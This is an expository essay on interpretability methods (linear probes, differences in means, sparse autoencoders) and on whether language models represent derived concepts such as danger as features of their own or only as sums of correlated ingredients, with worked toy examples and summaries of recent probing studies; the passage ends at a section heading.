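# Does a Model Represent an Abstract Concept or Only Its Correlated Ingredients?

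## Concept directions and the two explanations of them

A concept direction is a direction in the space of a neural network's internal numbers that researchers use to measure how strongly an abstract concept, such as danger, deception or pain, is present in whatever the network is processing. They find it by comparing the network's internal state on inputs that contain the concept with its state on inputs that lack it. This work is part of interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. A direction that reliably tracked deception inside a language model could be used to flag it with little computation. But deceptive texts also differ from honest ones in many other ways, and a direction can separate the two groups just by adding up those other differences.

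### Activations, features and probes

Most of this research concerns large language models, which take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and predict the next one. Such a model is a stack of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers treat this list as a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per number. Llama-3-8B, a fairly small open model, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token in each. Every layer adds its results to the vector it receives and passes on the sum, so the vector at any depth is a running total of what all the earlier parts of the model have contributed (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field's methods).

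A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes in this space, normally as a direction. Networks encode many more features than the vector has numbers by giving the features nearly perpendicular directions. A single number in the vector therefore rarely means anything by itself, which is why people look for directions.

The most common tool for finding a concept direction is a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Researchers fit the weights to labelled examples without changing the network. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) did this for ambition, envy, democracy and investigation. They defined each concept by a set of characteristics, then had a language model write pairs of short texts, one with the concept and one without, using the sentence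 structure of passages from free e-books. In one ambition pair, Jake announces a plan to reach a million followers this year, while Sarah merely needs the followers to see something. An automatic classifier re-labelled every text, and the team kept only the pairs whose two texts received opposite labels. They fed the texts (11,854 for ambition) through several models and trained probes at each layer. On Llama-3-8B, the probes did far better than chance at every layer except the bottom, where the model has not yet combined the last token with its context.

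The matched sentence structure removes many giveaways but cannot remove all of them. Jake's sentence has a target number and a deadline, Sarah's has neither, and texts about ambition presumably mention numbers and deadlines more often than other texts do.

The usual metric for a probe is AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so the choice of threshold doesn't affect it.

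There is an even simpler way to get a direction, the difference in means. Average the activations $x$ over the positive examples, average them over the negative examples, and subtract:

$$v = \mu_+ - \mu_- = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i=1}^{n_+} x_i^{+} \;-\; \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{j=1}^{n_-} x_j^{-}$$

With matched pairs, $v$ also equals the average difference within pairs, as *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) notes, so whatever the two members of a pair share cancels out. The vector also depends on the choice of negatives, so subtracting negative sentiment from positive sentiment gives a different vector than subtracting no sentiment at all. To score a new input with activations $x$, one projects them onto $v$ by computing $v \cdot x$. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) spells out the usual interpretation, which is that an input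 further along the direction has more of the concept, but the subtraction does not guarantee this.

Probes and differences in means both need a concept to start from. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a second network, trained to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j a_j f_j, \qquad \text{minimising } \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |a_j|$$

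Here $f_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, $a_j$ is its strength on the current input and $b$ is a constant. The squared term penalises bad reconstructions, and the term with $\lambda$ keeps most of the $a_j$ at zero. According to the survey, the dictionary usually has 16 to 128 times as many entries as the activation vector has numbers. Researchers work out afterwards what each entry responds to.

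All of these methods involve only observing the model's activations, whereas ablation and steering change them. Ablation removes a direction or feature from the activations, for instance by setting its strength to zero or to its average, to see what changes. Steering adds a multiple of a direction, $x \leftarrow x + \alpha v$, to see how the output changes.

### An own feature or a bundle

Danger and deception are derived concepts, meaning that their presence depends on how several simpler facts combine. The "ingredients" of a concept are those simpler facts and anything else that usually occurs with them. A direction may predict danger well because the network has an "own feature" for danger, which tracks danger as the ingredients vary and which later computation uses as a representation of danger. Alternatively, the network may have no such feature, and the direction may add up a "bundle",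 a set of ingredient features that jointly predict danger.

A bundle of ingredients can predict a concept perfectly. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) discusses a toy network with a separate neuron for every combination of colour and shape, such as red circles or red squares. A linear probe on this network can predict "red" perfectly by putting weight on every neuron for a red shape. Even so, Olah argues, it would be odd to say that the network has a red feature. A later layer could add up the red neurons, but until one does, nothing in the network represents redness. A network with one neuron per colour and one per shape does have a red feature, though the probe is equally accurate on both networks.

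Whether a sparse autoencoder has a dictionary entry for the concept does not settle the question, because the entries can themselves be blends. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) describes a second autoencoder that rebuilds the first one's dictionary entries from simpler parts, about four per entry on average. In an example recounted in *MetaSAEs* (2026), an entry for Einstein was split into "scientist", "German" and "famous person". Correlation can also cause an autoencoder to blend features that are separate. In a small simulation in *Feature Hedging* (2025), one feature occurs only when another does, and then only a fifth of the time. An autoencoder with room for a single entry mixed some of the rarer feature into that entry, and a heavier penalty for using many features did not prevent this.

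### The lion behind glass

The difference between the two explanations is easiest to see in a case small enough to work through by hand. Say that danger requires a hazard ($H$), a person close enough for the hazard to reach ($E$), and no protection between them ($U$). Each is 0 or 1, and there is danger only when all three are 1. Suppose the network encodes the three ingredients as perpendicular directions of length 1, and that nothing else varies from scene to scene:

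$$x = x_0 + H d_H + E d_E + U d_U$$

A researcher collects dangerous scenes in which a lion and a person meet on open ground (1,1,1), and safe scenes with none of the three (0,0,0). The difference in means is $v = d_H + d_E + d_U$. Apart from a constant, every scene's score is $H + E + U$. The dangerous scenes score 3 and the safe ones 0, so the natural threshold is 1.5, which classifies every training scene correctly.

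The arithmetic is correct. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) states that a difference in means approximately isolates a target direction only if everything else has a similar average in both groups. In these scenes, each ingredient averages 1 in the dangerous group and 0 in the safe one, so the direction includes all three equally. Here is how the direction does on all eight combinations.

| $H, E, U$ | Scene | Danger? | Score | Alarm at 1.5? | Alarm at 2.5? |
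|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0,0,0 | Empty cage behind glass, nobody about | no | 0 | no | no |
| 1,0,0 | Lion behind glass, nobody about | no | 1 | no | no |
| 0,1,0 | Visitor at the glass of an empty cage | no | 1 | no | no |
| 0,0,1 | Empty open ground | no | 1 | no | no |
| 1,1,0 | Lion behind glass, visitor in front | no | 2 | **yes** | no |
| 1,0,1 | Lion on open ground, nobody near | no | 2 | **yes** | no |
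| 0,1,1 | Person on open ground, no lion | no | 2 | **yes** | no |
| 1,1,1 | Lion and person on open ground | yes | 3 | yes | yes |

With the threshold at 1.5, three of the eight cells are false alarms, including the one for a person standing in a field. A separate feature for danger would not activate in any of those three, so the test seems to work so far.

But look at the ranking. The one dangerous scene outscores all the others, so the AUROC over the eight cells is 1, false alarms and all. Training on all eight cells would not even change the direction: each ingredient averages 1 in the dangerous scene and 3/7 over the seven safe ones, so the difference is 4/7 for every ingredient and the weights stay equal. Only the threshold has to move. Put it at 2.5 and the sum is right in all eight cells, exactly as an own feature that computed $H \times E \times U$ would be. (Klein (2026), in *Decodability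 Is Not Validity*, has an even smaller example, with a target $T$ and a nuisance $N$, meaning a distinct property that may be correlated with the target. If both are 0 or 1, then $T$ and $T + \alpha N$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, each have an AUROC of 1, and only one of them moves when $N$ alone changes.)

So a test set that contains every combination of the ingredients can still fail to separate the two explanations if it doesn't vary how strong each ingredient is. Suppose the hazard has strength 2, perhaps because the lion is particularly large, and it is behind glass with a visitor in front. The sum is 2 + 1 + 0 = 3, which is over the threshold, so it gives a false alarm again. The concept's own feature gives 2 × 1 × 0 = 0.

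One might reply that the weights simply need adjusting, and for this scene that is true. Weights of 1, 2 and 2 with a threshold of 4.5 handle hazards of strength 0, 1 and 2 correctly. The repair stops working once closeness comes in degrees too. A strong hazard with nobody near (2,0,1) is safe, and so is a person very close to no hazard at all (0,2,1). The dangerous scene (1,1,1) lies exactly halfway between them. Any weighted sum takes, at the halfway point, the average of its values at the two ends, so if both safe scenes fall below the threshold then the dangerous one does as well. No choice of weights on these three ingredients gets all three scenes right. (A probe with more machinery than a weighted sum could, by multiplying the ingredients itself, but then its success would tell us about the probe.)

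The inference from failure is also weaker than it looks. Suppose the network does have a separate feature for danger, with a direction $d_D$ alongside the other three. The researcher who trains on (0,0,0) and (1,1,1) now gets $v = d_H + d_E + d_U + d_D$, because danger also differs between the groups. Dangerous scenes score 4, so the halfway threshold is 2, which is also the score of the lion behind glass. The direction can therefore be unreliable even if the network represents danger well, because it may mix the danger feature with its ingredients.

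Everything above also relies on scenes in which some ingredients are present without the others. If the only scenes are (0,0,0) and (1,1,1), 64 yes-or-no rules over the three ingredients fit the data perfectly, including danger itself, "there is a lion", "somebody is near" and "at least two of the three". The difference in means gives equal weights because of how the method works and because the three directions have equal length. The data do not support equal weights over other choices, and a million more scenes of the same two kinds would not change that. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) make the general point in a footnote to *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They say that if two concepts are completely correlated in the data, no model can be expected to disentangle them without assumptions, but that in theory a couple of examples with one concept and not the other are enough.

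In practice, natural data rarely have perfect correlations, but they have many strong ones. If the ingredients occur separately in one scene out of a hundred, a probe that misclassifies only those scenes still scores 99%. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that probe classifiers often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on spurious correlates.

### Evidence that could separate them

Each of the available tests can be applied to the lion example. In a controlled contrast, a researcher changes one ingredient and holds the others fixed. Removing the glass raises the sum by 1 whether or not there is a lion behind it, while a dedicated danger feature responds only if the lion and the visitor are both there. An out-of-distribution test uses inputs that differ systematically from the training data, such as gas leaks in place of lions, and a direction that relied on the look of lions should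 do badly on them. Ablation can remove the hazard direction at a layer after the network has computed danger; the sum then loses a term, while a dedicated feature keeps its value. Steering with the summed direction adds the lion, the person and the missing glass to the activations together, so any of them could cause a change in the output. Interventions such as ablation and steering can test whether an internal variable is necessary, sufficient or causally relevant for a behaviour, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, but only on the inputs tested. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) separates four claims: that a feature tracks a concept, that editing it changes a behaviour, that its natural values are enough to reproduce the behaviour, and that the model's own computation depends on it. A dedicated feature has to meet the last condition, and a successful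 steering experiment does not establish it, because steering can push a feature far outside the range of values it takes on ordinary inputs.

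## How a network can hold a derived concept as a feature of its own

It takes very little machinery to build a danger feature out of its ingredients. The simplest kind of neuron adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, then outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose one such neuron receives the three ingredients of the lion example with weights of 1 and a constant of −2:

$$D = \max(0,\; H + E + U - 2)$$

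With yes-or-no ingredients, $D$ is 1 when the lion meets the person on open ground and 0 in the other seven scenes. If the layer then adds $D\,d_D$ to the activations, later layers can get danger from a single direction.

The neuron still gets the large lion behind glass wrong, since 2 + 1 + 0 − 2 = 1, the same as for real danger. Taking the smallest of the three strengths would fix this, and neurons can do that in two steps because $\min(a, b) = a - \max(0, a - b)$. But a network may well learn the simpler version, and later layers would then use a variable for danger that is too high for large lions. Whether that variable represents danger depends on what one requires of a concept.

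### Concepts as symbols with parts

The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that concepts are symbols in the mind. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2022) lists five conditions he set for them in 1998. Concepts must act as causes and effects in thinking, apply to things in the world, and be constituents of thoughts and of one another, so that "grey car" gets its meaning from "grey" and "car". Many of them must be learned. Concepts must also be public, meaning that two people can have literally the same one.

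Lovering and Pavlick turned most of this into four tests and ran them on five image networks, three of them pretrained on large collections of pictures. The test images came in 18 classes with made-up names. Each class combined a layout (horizontal, vertical or ring), a shape (rectangle, oval or polygon) and an outline (clean or fuzzy). For example, a "dax" is a horizontal arrangement of ovals with clean outlines. A linear classifier on top of each network predicted the class.

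The groundedness test measures whether a network's answer depends on the properties that define the class. The team rendered the same scene in every combination of layout, shape and outline, and the networks classified about 98% of the images correctly. In a harder version, 99% of the training images in each class had that class's own colour. The pretrained networks still classified about 75% of images correctly when colour no longer indicated the class, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

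Reusability requires "horizontal" to have the same representation in the network whether the shapes are ovals or rectangles. A probe trained on each layout in only one class was about 75% accurate on new classes, and probes with more varied training did better. To test modularity, the team erased one property from the network's output and found that the other two were mostly still readable.

All the networks failed the causality test. A dax differs from a "slup" only in layout, so erasing layout should have stopped the classifier from telling them apart, but it still did so far better than chance. Erasing more directions made the classifier worse at everything, including recognizing properties that the erasure should have left intact.

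This failure has two possible explanations. Lovering and Pavlick suggest that the network may hold "dax" as a symbol alongside its parts, and that the classifier uses only the composite. In that case the network has a separate feature for "dax", and we should expect it to fail the test, just as a danger feature survives if the lion direction is removed after the network has computed danger. But the erasure removed only the most prominent direction for each property, so the classifier may instead have used layout information that remained elsewhere.

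They also looked for the composite forming across layers. The parts became readable at earlier layers than the classes, and class accuracy was close to what combining the part probes would give. But until the last layer, the part probes' mistakes on individual images were only weakly related to the class classifier's mistakes. That doesn't settle the question either, since both may have been guessing on the images they got wrong.

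The requirements have not changed much since. *J-Space*, a 2026 explainer on a newer interpretability method, requires a way to identify the representation, evidence that it has a causal role, and evidence that the same representation is used in different contexts.

### Concepts as clusters of properties

A bundle looks like a second-rate concept under Fodor's conditions but an ordinary one under prototype theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), prototype theory says that something falls under a concept if it has enough of the properties the concept encodes. This is roughly a sum with a threshold. In the lion example, the alarm on the difference-in-means direction is set at 1.5 and goes off whenever two of the three ingredients are present, so the direction is a prototype of danger. If human concepts work this way, finding a bundle in a network is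 no reason to conclude that the real concept is missing.

There is good evidence that people use prototypes. They judge apples to be more typical fruit than plums, and they classify apples as fruit more quickly. Attempts to define concepts have a poor record. Philosophers, for example, have tried for decades to define knowledge and still don't agree.

Prototypes don't account well for considered judgments. Most people, including children, think a dog remains a dog after surgery to make it look like a raccoon. The scene of the visitor in front of the lion's glass likewise has most features of a dangerous scene, but on reflection it isn't dangerous. Prototypes also don't account well for combined concepts. The typical pet fish is brightly coloured, and neither the typical pet nor the typical fish explains why. Some philosophers therefore propose that a concept has several structures, with a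 prototype for quick classification and something else for careful reasoning.

Fodor's own view of single-word concepts was more extreme, namely that they have no parts at all and get their content from their relation to the world. Danger would then have no constituents, and a nearby lion would only be evidence of it. ("Dax", one word with three parts, is already a departure from this.)

I think much of this dispute can be set aside for networks.

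A network has its own feature for danger if it computes one number that later layers use for danger. This is a separate question from how danger is defined. If danger is a prototype concept that applies when two of three ingredients are present, a network that adds up the ingredients and passes the total to later layers has a feature for it. If only the researcher's probe does the adding, the network represents just the ingredients.

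The clusters that researchers find in networks also don't look much like human prototypes. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) compared words by the sparse-autoencoder entries they activate. If those entries worked like the properties in a prototype, "robin" should share more of them with "bird" than "penguin" does. In Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, the overlap was essentially uncorrelated with people's judgments of how typical the items are.

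### Which dictionary is basic

Calling danger derived and its ingredients simple assumes that some features are more basic than others. Results from autoencoders do not clearly support this assumption, because a larger dictionary can contain more compounds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, entries for "blue" and "square" in a small dictionary combine into an entry for "blue square" in a larger one. When the researchers broke the larger dictionary's entries into parts, the parts resembled the entries of a dictionary trained directly on the activations with about as many entries as there were parts.

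The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq has an example in which neither dictionary is the right one. Imagine a model that knows a thousand animals and places them all in a space of fifty dimensions, one for each attribute such as size or furriness. Every animal direction $f_i$ is then a particular mixture of the attribute directions $f'_j$, and the same activations have two descriptions:

$$a = \sum_{i=1}^{1000} c_i f_i = \sum_{j=1}^{50} c'_j f'_j$$

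Some of the model's circuits (small parts of its computation) look up facts about elephants, and they read the elephant direction. Others infer that a furry animal may be bad for someone with allergies, and they read furriness. The allergy circuit has up to a thousand small connections in the animal dictionary, and the elephant circuit has fifty in the attribute dictionary. Combining the two dictionaries doesn't work, because each already sums to the full activations, so together they sum to twice that. Halving every strength corrects the total, but then the strength listed for "elephant" is half of what the elephant circuit reads.

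This model could not represent an elephant and a rabbit with exactly the same attributes as different animals, so one could object that it has no concept of an elephant, only of attributes such as large and grey. The elephant direction is still special, because circuits read that direction and not the countless other mixtures of attributes. In fifty dimensions, each attribute typically contributes about $1/\sqrt{50}$, or 0.14, to an animal vector of length 1, so making the elephant tiny or pink only slightly changes its score along the elephant direction.

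Both sides have a point, because a concept has to meet two requirements to be a feature of its own, and each side relies on a different one. Later computation uses "elephant" as such, but "elephant" cannot vary independently of its ingredients. Downstream use seems the better tiebreaker, since it depends on the network rather than on which dictionary a researcher prefers. It also allows a derived concept and its ingredients to be features at the same layer. Finding out what circuits read means starting from the network's weights, and Bushnaq's posts from May and June 2026 are about interpreting and decomposing those weights.

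### The case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the opposite view, that there is one basic dictionary and that autoencoders recover more of it as they grow. They start from a postulate:

$$f(x) = A\,z(x)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's vector for a text $x$, the columns of $A$ are the directions of $M$ atomic features, and $z(x)$ lists how strongly each feature is present. The strengths are nonnegative, and at most $K$ of them are above zero for any text. The directions must also be far enough apart that two different lists of this kind never produce the same vector.

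From this they prove that the dictionary is unique in a fairly strong sense. No other dictionary that reproduces every vector exactly can use fewer than $K$ features per text, and any dictionary with fewer than $M$ entries needs at least $2K$ of them for some texts. They illustrate this with a person who looks out of the window every day and sees a tree by a sidewalk. The word "sidewalktree" would save space, but to describe a tree alone, the person would have to say "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". That vocabulary has as many words as one with "tree" and "sidewalk", and it makes descriptions longer.

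Under the proof's richness condition, every set of $K$ atoms must occur, with strengths varied enough that they don't all fall into a few lower-dimensional slices. Derived concepts break this condition, so the uniqueness theorem doesn't apply to them. For example, if danger and its three ingredients are all atoms, no text can have all the ingredients without danger, or danger without a hazard. A further theorem allows some dependence, in families where a general "parent" feature is active whenever a more specific "child" is, but it requires each child to have only one parent, and danger has three, which are its ingredients.

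Real autoencoders are also much smaller than the supposed dictionary. The team proves that, under suitable conditions, these smaller autoencoders should still find the atoms most common in the training data. A danger feature can't be more common than its rarest ingredient, so it will probably appear only in larger dictionaries, and its absence from a small one is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

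The theory makes three predictions, which the team tested with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries:

- Many entries in a small dictionary should persist in all larger ones. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of size 4,096 had a close match in every larger dictionary.
- Dictionaries trained on different texts should overlap. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variation.
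- Large dictionaries should contain both parents and children. On letter prefixes, places and species, recovery was best at the two largest sizes, and some parent features disappeared at middling sizes and then came back.

These results support the theory, and the comparison with principal components makes it less likely that the overlap just reflects similar data. But the study used text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for purposes such as search. That vector is the model's output, so no later layers use it. Although the experiments can show that a feature is stable across dictionaries, they can't show that a network uses it. The features that give the sparsest description may not even be the ones a network uses. In the animal model, naming one animal is a sparser description than listing fifty attributes, but some circuits use only the attributes.

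### Splitting and absorption

The returning parent features are relevant to a long-standing concern about autoencoders. In feature splitting, a general entry in a small dictionary splits into more specific entries in a larger one. In absorption, the general entry remains but fails to activate on some of its cases because a more specific entry activates on them instead.

Peng and colleagues explain both with an example about pets. Suppose the true features are "pet", "dog" and "cat". With one entry, the autoencoder learns mostly "pet" with a little of the other two, and the entry is active for every pet. With two entries, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no single entry is active for all pets. With three, it can learn all three features. The two-entry solution needs only one active entry per text instead of two, so too strict a limit on active entries can produce it even when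 the autoencoder has plenty of entries available.

The same thing happens with a real feature for the prefix "a". For each two-letter prefix, the table gives the share of inputs on which the "a" entry is active.

| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At the middle size, separate entries for "ab", "ap" and "as" each include some of the "a" direction. The dip disappears when the smaller dictionaries are allowed as many active entries as the largest ones. This suggests that the splitting came mainly from the limit on active entries, and that the model represented "a" all along.

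Autoencoders in current use still show absorption. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) tested several designs on images and found two forms of it. An active "tennis racket" entry may switch the "tennis" entry off, or "tennis" may weaken gradually as "tennis racket" gets stronger. A danger entry with this defect could fail to activate on lion attacks because a "lion attack" entry had absorbed them. General harm features built from specific ones could fail in the same way.

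Absorption is probably not the only reason entries switch off, though. When Bolik and colleagues added adjectives to nouns, turning "shovel" into "yellow shovel", 20% to 60% of the entries active on the plain noun typically switched off, and the share grew with more adjectives. Autoencoders designed to reduce absorption showed much the same pattern. Many of the lost entries had been active in earlier layers, so the model had not necessarily lost the information. A danger entry that switches off when the scene changes is therefore weak evidence that the network has stopped representing danger.

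### Storing a feature and reading it

Even a feature with its own direction may be hard to read from the activations. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates two claims that people often confuse. Linear representation means that the activations are a sum of feature directions $a_i$, each multiplied by the feature's strength $z_i$. Linear accessibility means that each feature has a probe direction $b_i$ whose dot product with the activations gives $z_i$, up to a small error.

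The direction that stores a concept can differ from the direction that best detects it. Suppose a network stores "cat" along $(1, 0)$ and "happy" along $(1, 1)$. The probe $(1, -1)$ detects "cat" perfectly, because it gives 1 for the cat direction and 0 for the happy one. If happiness is equally common in texts with and without cats, the difference in means between those two groups is $(1, 0)$, the direction that stores "cat". But projecting onto $(1, 0)$ gives a happy text with no cat a score of 1, the same as a text with a cat and no happiness. A difference in means can therefore find the direction that stores a concept and still be a bad detector for that concept.

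When thousands of features share a space, each active feature slightly disturbs the reading of the others. If $k$ features are active at once, keeping each one's contribution to the error below $\epsilon/k$ keeps the total below $\epsilon$. Fitting $m$ directions into a space with overlaps that small takes on the order of $k^2 \log m / \epsilon^2$ dimensions. Garg and colleagues prove that linear reading can't do much better than this quadratic growth in $k$. A non-linear method can recover the features from about $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions. Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly doubles the number of dimensions needed for non-linear reading and quadruples it for linear reading.

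A network could therefore store danger along its own direction, in a space so crowded that no linear probe reads it accurately. A probe can also accurately read a concept that has no direction of its own, as with "red" in Olah's toy network. Garg and colleagues show that adding a constant and an activation function to a linear probe, which makes it much like a neuron in the next layer, barely raises the number of features it can handle. So if danger is too crowded for a linear probe to read, a single neuron in the next layer will have trouble reading it too.

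## Why an accurate probe does not settle the question

A probe can make almost no mistakes and still respond to something besides its target. In Klein's small example, the scores $T$ and $T + \alpha N$ both have an AUROC of 1, because when $\alpha$ is below 1 the nuisance $N$ never makes a negative case score higher than a positive one.

How much this matters depends on how large $\alpha$ is in real probes, which is what Klein's study from November 2026 measured.

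### Measuring what else a probe tracks

Klein used four pairs of target and nuisance. In restaurant reviews, the target is the writer's opinion of the service and the nuisance is their opinion of the food. In short biographies, the target is whether the person is a surgeon or a nurse, and the nuisance is their gender. The other two pairs use Amazon reviews, with negative sentiment as the target. The nuisance is negation ("not", "never") in one and first-person wording ("I", "my") in the other.

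Klein ran the texts through two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and averaged the activations over each text at seven depths in each model. Klein then fitted three kinds of probe: differences in means, logistic regressions (the usual linear probe) and partial least squares, a regression that first compresses the activations to a few directions. Varying the settings gave 70 probes for each pair and model. For another 35, Klein projected out the nuisance before fitting.

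The study also needed edits that change only the nuisance. Crowd workers had already written such edits for the restaurant reviews. For the other pairs, a language model swapped pronouns and first names, or changed "doesn't work" to "fails". Klein kept an edit only if two language-model judges both accepted it, which left 41% of the restaurant edits and 93% of the biography edits. Placebo edits, which replace neutral words with synonyms, showed how much a score changes when neither the concept nor the nuisance does.

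There are four main measures:

- Decodability is the AUROC for $T$ on test data with the same correlation between $T$ and $N$ as the training data.
- Leakage is how well the score predicts $N$ among texts with the same $T$. It is the distance of that AUROC from 0.5, averaged over the two values of $T$.
- Conflict is the AUROC for $T$ on only those texts where $T$ and $N$ disagree.
- The counterfactual nuisance shift is the average change in the score when an edit flips only $N$, divided by the average gap between the two classes of $T$. At 1, changing the nuisance moves the score as far as changing the target does.

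Applying them to $T$ and $T + \alpha N$ shows how they differ.

| Measure | Score $T$ | Score $T + \alpha N$ |
|---|---|---|
| Decodability | 1 | 1 |
| Leakage | 0 | 0.5 |
| Conflict | 1 | 1 |
| Nuisance shift | 0 | $\alpha$ |

Conflict doesn't detect the nuisance in this example because the scores have no noise. In real data, a weight on $N$ pushes the score the wrong way in exactly the texts where $T$ and $N$ differ, so more cases end up in the wrong order. But a high conflict value doesn't prove that a probe is good. The score $-N$ doesn't use the target, yet it gets a perfect 1 because $N$ is always the opposite of $T$ in those texts.

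### Equally accurate probes, different readings

Klein first trained the probes on data in which $T$ and $N$ agreed 90% of the time. Many were statistically equivalent to the most accurate probe, meaning that the 90% confidence interval for the difference in AUROC lay within 0.01 of zero. The table gives the range of nuisance shifts among the equivalent probes.

| Setting | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
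| Service / food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Occupation / gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Sentiment / negation | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Sentiment / first person | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

Rewriting only what a review said about the food moved the "service" score of the worst restaurant probe most of the way to the opposite class. On the biographies, 65 of the 70 Qwen probes had equivalent accuracy, yet some were over four times as sensitive to gender as others.

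Small differences in accuracy also didn't help to pick the better probes. Among the competitive ones, the rank correlation between decodability and nuisance shift ranged from −0.61 to +0.38, depending on the setting and model. Checking that a probe responds to the target didn't help either, because every near-best restaurant probe responded strongly to edits of the service opinion (0.84 to 1.19 of the class gap), regardless of how it responded to food.

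The two Amazon pairs suggest that the problem comes from the training set, because a probe can pick up a nuisance that is unrelated to its target elsewhere. In natural reviews, negation is about twice as common in negative reviews as in positive ones, while first-person wording is equally common in both. Yet when Klein made each nuisance agree with sentiment 90% of the time in the training set, the median shift was larger for first person (0.12 to 0.17) than for negation (0.05 to 0.06).

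### What the repairs fix

The obvious repair is to train on data in which $T$ and $N$ are uncorrelated. A short calculation shows what this should do to a difference in means. Let the activations be $x = Tu + Nv$, where $u$ and $v$ have length 1, and let $T$ and $N$ agree in a share $\rho$ of the data. The difference in means is then

$$w = u + (2\rho - 1)\,v$$

At $\rho = 0.9$, with perpendicular $u$ and $v$, flipping $N$ moves the score by 0.8 of the class gap. Klein's simulation, which adds noise, gave about 0.75. At $\rho = 0.5$, the second term is zero, so flipping $N$ does not move the score.

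In the real data, decorrelated training brought the average shift close to zero for occupation and for both Amazon pairs. It worked less well on the restaurant reviews, where near-best Qwen probes still had shifts of 0.02 to 0.28. Edits that move the score in opposite directions also cancel out in an average. The median absolute shift in the score was 0.25 for the restaurant edits, compared with 0.06 for the placebos.

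The calculation explains this remainder too. If $u$ and $v$ are not perpendicular, the difference in means on decorrelated data is still $u$, and flipping $N$ moves the score by $u \cdot v$. As with "cat" and "happy", the direction that stores a concept is a poor detector of it. The service and food directions in the restaurant data overlapped heavily, with a cosine of 0.65 to 0.83. This overlap affected logistic probes much less than it affected differences in means.

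Researchers often cannot collect decorrelated data, so Klein tested two repairs that need only nuisance labels: projecting out the nuisance before fitting the probe, and choosing among trained probes by conflict value instead of accuracy. The table gives the resulting shifts under 90% correlation, for Qwen and then Gemma.

| Setting | Most accurate probe | Highest conflict value | Highest conflict value, erased probes included |
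|---|---|---|---|
| Service / food | 0.69, 0.41 | 0.54, 0.26 | 0.34, 0.11 |
| Occupation / gender | 0.22, 0.24 | 0.13, 0.14 | 0.03, 0.02 |
| Sentiment / negation | 0.04, 0.04 | 0.04, 0.03 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| Sentiment / first person | 0.17, 0.10 | 0.11, 0.08 | 0.07, 0.04 |

Combining the two lowered average AUROC by at most 0.007, so it is hard to justify using the most accurate probe by default. But with Qwen, a third of the class gap remained on the restaurant reviews. Choosing probes by low leakage was less reliable and made the negation probes slightly worse.

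A more worrying case is in an appendix on toxic comments, where the nuisance was whether a comment mentions Muslims or LGBTQ people. The near-best probes had conflict values below 0.5, so they tended to rank harmless comments about these groups as more toxic than toxic comments that mention neither. The edits in this setting were poor because swapping the group often changed the claim, but the conflict value doesn't depend on edits.

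All of these repairs require someone to name the nuisance first, and Klein tested only one nuisance at a time. Two other language models checked a sample of the accepted negation edits, and each judged 12% to 22% of them to be wrong. Changing an ingredient also sometimes changes the concept. Removing the lion's glass can create danger, so the nuisance shift makes sense only in scenes where the danger stays the same, such as an empty cage.

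### Why probes use features they don't need

A probe often uses the ingredients even when the network has a perfect feature for the concept. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* for classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the closest training examples. Logistic regression approaches the same solution on separable data if it trains for long enough.

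Suppose each example has a concept feature $z_p$, whose sign always matches the label, and a correlated feature $z_m$. The examples closest to the boundary are a positive at $(1, 0.5)$ and a negative at $(-1, -0.5)$. A probe that uses only $z_p$ has a margin of 1. A probe that weights $z_p$ and $z_m$ in the ratio 1 to 0.5 has a margin of $\sqrt{1.25}$, about 1.12, so training favors it. Both probes classify these examples correctly, but the second gives a new positive at $(1, -2.5)$ a score of $1 - 1.25 = -0.25$ and misclassifies it.

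A correlation can tilt the probe even if it holds only for the examples nearest the boundary. A training set may therefore look well balanced overall and still produce a tilted probe, if these few examples all have the same bias.

Kumar and colleagues also showed that the tilt interferes with attempts to remove a concept. They took classifiers that did not use the concept and repeatedly projected out what a probe for it had found. With correlated data, the classifiers' accuracy on their own task fell to chance on a language-inference dataset and below 60% on two sets of tweets. A drop in accuracy after removal therefore does not by itself show that a classifier used the concept.

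### Control tasks answer a narrower question

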